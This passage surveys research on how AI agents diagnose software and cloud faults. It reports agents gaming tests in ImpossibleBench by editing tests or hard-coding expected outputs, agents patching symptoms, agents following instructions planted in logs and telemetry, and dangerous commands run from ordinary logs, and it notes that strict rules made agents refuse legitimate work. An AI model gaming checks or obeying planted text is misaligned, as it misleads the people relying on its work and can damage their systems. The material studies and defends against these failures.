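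In the main comparison, seven proprietary models made two attempts at each of 64 tasks from 13 of the environments. They found the cause in 48% of runs on average, from 19.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 68.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On average, 18% of a model's correct answers were unsupported. That share was between 15% and 23% for every model, with no clear trend from weaker to stronger ones.

These averages don't describe silent faults alone, because about two thirds of the runs began with an explicit failure such as an error or a failed test. The two groups gave quite different results:

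| What the agent started from | Runs | Cause found | Unsupported share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explicit failure | 602 | 54% | 23% |
| A silent fault | 294 | 36% | 0% |

Agents found the cause of a silent fault less often, but whenever they did, they had inspected enough of the path. All 75 unsupported correct answers came from runs with an explicit failure, so the lucky guess in the exchange-rate example never happened in this comparison. This is probably because error text can let an agent skip the investigation. For example, if somebody renames a column, the error message includes the missing column's name. In a pilot study, GPT-5 identified the cause of such faults every time, but its answers were unsupported in 92% of runs.

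A small experiment with GPT-5 mini supports this explanation. When researchers withheld the logs and replaced the precise symptom with a general category, the model found the cause in two of 20 runs, down from seven, and gave no unsupported correct answers. In another test, withholding only the logs barely changed GPT-5's results, so the wording of the symptom seems to matter more than the logs.

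"Unsupported" is a harsh label for some of these answers. The name of a missing column is itself evidence, and a programmer might also go straight from it to the cause. The measure accepts only one evidence path per task, so in seven of the 64 tasks an agent could take a shortest route from the symptom to the cause and still cover less than half of that path.

Inspecting an object doesn't prove that the answer depended on it, either. In a pilot with one model, Kwok and colleagues hid the contents of each object on the path as the agent opened it, and only two of 17 grounded answers changed. The 18% is therefore the share of correct answers the agent reached without covering the expected path, and some of those answers may have been based on good evidence.

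### Training agents to look

The same measure can serve as a training reward. Kwok and colleagues had a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters attempt each training task twelve times, and reinforced the attempts that found the cause and covered more of the path. On about 500 separate test runs, the model's accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.7%, and the grounded share of its correct answers from 83.7% to 94.6%. Supervised training on prepared examples lowered accuracy to 17.1% and the grounded share to 47.9%.

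The evidence reward may explain only part of the improvement. In a control experiment on renamed columns, rewarding only correct answers raised the grounded share from 38% to 71%, and adding the evidence reward raised it to 79%, so most of the gain there came from training on the tasks rather than from the evidence reward. The method also failed with a second model, which almost never covered the path on its own and left few good attempts for training to reinforce.

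For some faults that raise no error, the user's account of what they wanted is the only sign that anything is wrong. Kwok and colleagues collected real requests from database users whose queries ran without errors but answered a different question. One user wanted cards that met three of four criteria, but the query required all four. GPT-5.6 Sol identified the faulty query in 38 of 39 runs, DeepSeek V4 Flash in two of 40, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none of 40.

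The fault in these tasks was always in the report built on the user's query, so finding it required less tracing than in the exchange-rate example. Still, the result for GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a strong model can find a silent fault when the user states the expected result precisely. Expected behaviour ranked low in the experiments on bug reports, perhaps because most of those bugs left other evidence.

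### Alerts that name only a symptom

Cloud applications consist of many small services that call one another, so a fault in one service often shows up as a failure in another. For *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) caused 754 faults of 57 types in two such applications, an online shop and a train-ticket system. They recorded the state of the system for each fault, and every agent investigated the same recordings by requesting logs, settings and lists of connections.

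In one case, the agent is told only that payments are failing. The failure shows up in the payment service, but the cause is a database that has been rejecting changes because it is in read-only mode. To find this out, the agent has to look up which services the payment service depends on, pick out the order service, and read that service's logs.

An answer counts as correct if it names both the faulty component and the type of fault. The eleven models averaged 59% on the shop, where the best score was 78%, and 49% on the ticket system, where the best was 68%. GPT-5 gave a correct answer with incomplete evidence in 33.1% of all cases on the shop and 29.4% on the ticket system.

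These figures aren't comparable with the 18% from *DataTrace*, though they look worse. They are shares of all cases, while the 18% is a share of correct answers, and Wang and colleagues require the complete evidence, while *DataTrace* requires only half. Their grader accepts alternative evidence, so the result can't be due to agents having to follow a single prescribed path. The agents also received a list of the possible components and fault types, which makes guessing easier than it would be in a real incident.

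A diagnosis that is correct only by luck is still a problem, because the engineer who has to act on it can't tell it from a confirmed one. Similarly, the survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) calls a log summary "unsafe when someone has to act on it" if nobody can trace it back to particular log lines and times.

### Crashes far from their cause

A stack trace can also send an agent to the wrong part of a program. *DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 120 bugs from 11 distributed systems, which spread their work over many machines. Only 45 had a visible crash site. Developers fixed 13 of these at the crash site, six nearby, and the other 26 in a different component.

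The crash site is only the last entry in a stack trace, so the faulty code may still appear among the earlier calls. But an agent that starts editing at the crash site would be in the wrong component in more than half of these cases. In ordinary Python projects, crashes probably happen close to the fault more often.

The agents in this benchmark had to identify the faulty blocks of code but not repair them. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, found 86.1% of the right files and 72.6% of the right blocks. Jiang and colleagues describe a recurring failure they call "tunnel vision", in which an agent settles early on a plausible explanation near the symptom and rarely recovers if the cause lies elsewhere. Reports that located the symptom but didn't name the faulty code were among the hardest.

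In a trial with six of the bugs, a repair agent edited a faulty block in 50.0% of attempts when it had a good diagnosis, 11.1% when it had none, and 0% when it had a poor one. A poor diagnosis may therefore be worse than none, though six bugs are too few to be sure.

*ConFL* (2026) describes a bug in the database Apache Druid. The stack trace named the class `WorkerTaskMonitor`, but the fault was in another class, `RemoteTaskRunner`, and occurred only when two operations happened in a particular order. The trace led FlexFL, a tool that uses a language model to locate faults from bug reports, to search only the class it named. The report for a second Druid bug named no class, and FlexFL chose a wrong one.

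An agent can look at the right line and still fail to fix the fault. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) examined 24 security flaws that the repair tool PatchAgent had failed to fix in ten attempts each. For nine of them, the tool never examined where the developers made their fix. For another nine, it looked at the correct line first, but the surrounding code then led it elsewhere. For the remaining six, it stayed on the correct line but couldn't write a working patch.

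### Patches that stop only the symptom

When a crash is the only sign of a fault, an agent can stop the crash without fixing the fault. *DebugRepair* (2026) gives an example from a Java charting library. A function that turns a number into a colour limits the number to the permitted range and stores the result as `v`, but then mistakenly uses the original number to calculate the colour. A number below the range produces an illegal colour value of −127, and the program crashes.

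One incorrect patch stopped the exception but left the wrong variable in the calculation. Nothing in the error message shows that the patch is wrong, but printing the intermediate values does. `v` is 0.0, as it should be, but the colour calculated on a later line is −127, so the mistake must lie between the two.

Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, tested three agents on 534 Linux kernel bugs that cause crashes. An automated testing tool had found the bugs, so each report consisted of machine-generated text and an input that triggers the crash. The agents stopped 74% of the crashes with their first patch, but only about 20% of the patches matched the developers' fix.

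The other patches weren't all bad. A language model judged the matches and accepted a patch only if its structure and logic were the same as the developers', so a sound repair of a different kind counted as a mismatch. But stopping the crash proves only that one input no longer triggers it, so the share of sound repairs is probably between 20% and 74%. Letting the agents rerun the crash as they worked raised the share of crashes they stopped by 29% according to the paper's abstract and 25% according to its text. However, a rerun that no longer crashes doesn't show whether the patch repaired the fault or hid it.

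Kwok and colleagues tested simple programs that patched data without diagnosing the fault. The programs filled in missing values or deleted duplicate rows, whatever the fault was. These blind patches restored the expected row counts and totals in 50.9% of 53 tasks, but changed the object that had caused the fault in only 5.7%. In the web shop, writing a default date into every empty cell would similarly satisfy a test that only counts rows.

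### Tests that contradict the task

Agents may also try to pass the visible tests instead of solving the task. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this in *ImpossibleBench* by altering the tests in two existing benchmarks to contradict the written description. In the web shop, the description might ask for one row per order while a test with three orders expects two rows. The researchers prompted the agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was flawed. Because an agent can pass the altered tests only by violating the description, the ideal score is 0%.

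When the researchers changed a single expected value, GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks. In another version, they kept the original check and added a contradictory one, so that no program could pass both without cheating. GPT-5 passed 54% of these tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognised the test's input and returned the expected value.

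The lower figure is the clearer evidence, because an agent can't take two checks that contradict each other as a more precise statement of what the user wants. It might take a single altered value that way, and on a vague task that would often be reasonable. The size of the task also seems to matter, since GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of short programming problems with one altered value.

Several changes to the set-up affected these rates:

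- **Wording.** On short problems with contradictory checks, GPT-5 passed 92% with a loose prompt that asked it to pass all tests and 1% with the strict one. For o3, the strict prompt still left a rate of 33%.
- **Access to the tests.** Hiding the tests lowered the rate to almost zero, but agents then solved fewer of the ordinary, unaltered tasks.
- **Feedback.** Allowing several submissions, with a report on the failed tests after each, raised average success on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%. It also raised the pass rate on tasks with contradictory checks from 33% to 38%.
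- **A way out.** When agents could flag a task for a person and stop, GPT-5's rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.

Test feedback thus helped agents on sound tasks but encouraged them to cheat on impossible ones. The effect of letting agents report a bad test fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading, since an agent that can only pass or fail has no reason to report one. The models all date from 2025, and current ones may behave differently.

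### Error messages from an attacker

An agent may also read text that someone has planted to mislead it. Logs often record what users or other programs have sent, so outsiders can influence their contents. Agents that automatically manage computer systems rely on telemetry, the logs and measurements that a running system produces. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker could manipulate this telemetry and lead an agent to damage the system it was managing. The survey *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes telemetry as "an observation channel that an adversary can write to".

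Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence that sanitises the telemetry before the agent reads it. This is practical because telemetry has a fixed structure and little of its useful content comes from users. In their experiments, it reliably blocked the attacks without making the agents worse at their normal work. It would be harder to apply to a bug report, which is almost entirely in the user's own words.

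*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as debugging assistants that read cloud logs. The share of trials in which a model carried out an instruction planted in the logs exactly as written ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. When the prompt told the models to report their findings and not make changes, the rate fell to zero or close to it for most of them, but Llama still followed the planted instruction in 30.0% of trials.

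Llama also ran dangerous commands in 44% of trials with harmless logs, some of which described completed repairs. An agent that treats everything in a log as an instruction can therefore do damage even without an attacker. Recognising a planted instruction didn't fully protect an agent either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 spotted the instruction in 72% of trials and never carried it out, but it ran some other command that Shah classed as dangerous in 19.4% of trials.

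Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, compared places where an agent might encounter planted text. They kept the wording and the task the same and changed only how the text reached the agent. The table shows how often the agent followed it:

| Where the planted text appeared | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| In a file | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| In a log | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| In a diagnostic message after the agent's own action | 93.3% | 97.8% |

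Judging from the percentages, each cell had only about 45 trials, but the differences are much too large to be chance. Agents trusted a message most when it came as a direct response to something they had just done. They also need that trust to benefit from genuine error messages, so they can't simply learn to ignore such messages.

General warnings in the prompt did little to protect the agents. Strict rules against particular operations worked much better, but also made the agents refuse legitimate work. Fu and colleagues suggest a system, which they haven't yet built or tested, that checks where a message came from and what its source has the authority to decide. For example, a test server can report that a test has failed, but it has no authority over the files on a developer's computer.

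Shah recommends measures that work even if nobody notices the planted text: giving the agent only the permissions it needs, requiring a person's approval for changes, and checking each command against rules before it runs. Filters that scanned incoming text for planted instructions missed almost all of them. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) similarly found that some risk remained with each of the four defences it tested for security monitoring, though it used only GPT-4o mini, an older model.

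### Checking one signal against another

An agent can check a signal against another source. It can query the service directly if a log looks suspicious, or compare a test with the description if the test looks wrong. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of checking into a system that verifies whether cloud infrastructure matches its specification. One agent decides what to verify, and another runs the checks. The system reaches a conclusion only after a set number of different tools have examined the same property.

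To simulate a broken tool, the researchers made either the log tool or the metrics tool return an empty result without an error. All the agents used the open model gpt-oss-120b. The table shows the share of tasks they completed:

| Agent | All tools working | Broken log tool | Broken metrics tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, one check | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
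| RIVA, two checks | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, three checks | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a broken tool, requiring two checks raised average success from 27.3% for the ordinary agent to 50.0%. But the broken tools had hardly hurt the ordinary agent, and two checks also helped when every tool worked, so the increase doesn't show that the second check caught false results. Abuzakuk and colleagues credit most of the gain with working tools to dividing the work between two agents, but the version with one check divided the work the same way and gained nothing. Checking each property a second time seems to have helped for some reason other than exposing faulty tools.

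Requiring three checks made every task fail, because the test environment didn't offer three different ways to examine the same property. An agent that can't find enough independent evidence would do better to give a less confident answer than to keep searching until it runs out of steps. An empty result is easier to doubt than a plausible but false one, so the experiment is weak evidence about stale exchange rates or planted messages.

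A second signal helps more when its errors are independent of the first's. If two signals are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong 1% of the time. If they draw on the same faulty source, both can be wrong as much as 10% of the time, in which case their agreement adds nothing. On the revenue dashboard, the payments table and the revenue table agree because both use yesterday's exchange rate. A useful check would compare that rate with one published elsewhere for the same day. Two messages from a service that an attacker controls aren't independent either, and neither are a patch and a test that an agent wrote from the same misreading of a report.

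When independent signals disagree, the agent has to decide which to believe. In *ImpossibleBench*, the tests openly contradicted the task description, and agents often followed the tests despite instructions in the prompt not to. GPT-5 followed the tests much less often when it could refer the conflict to a person.
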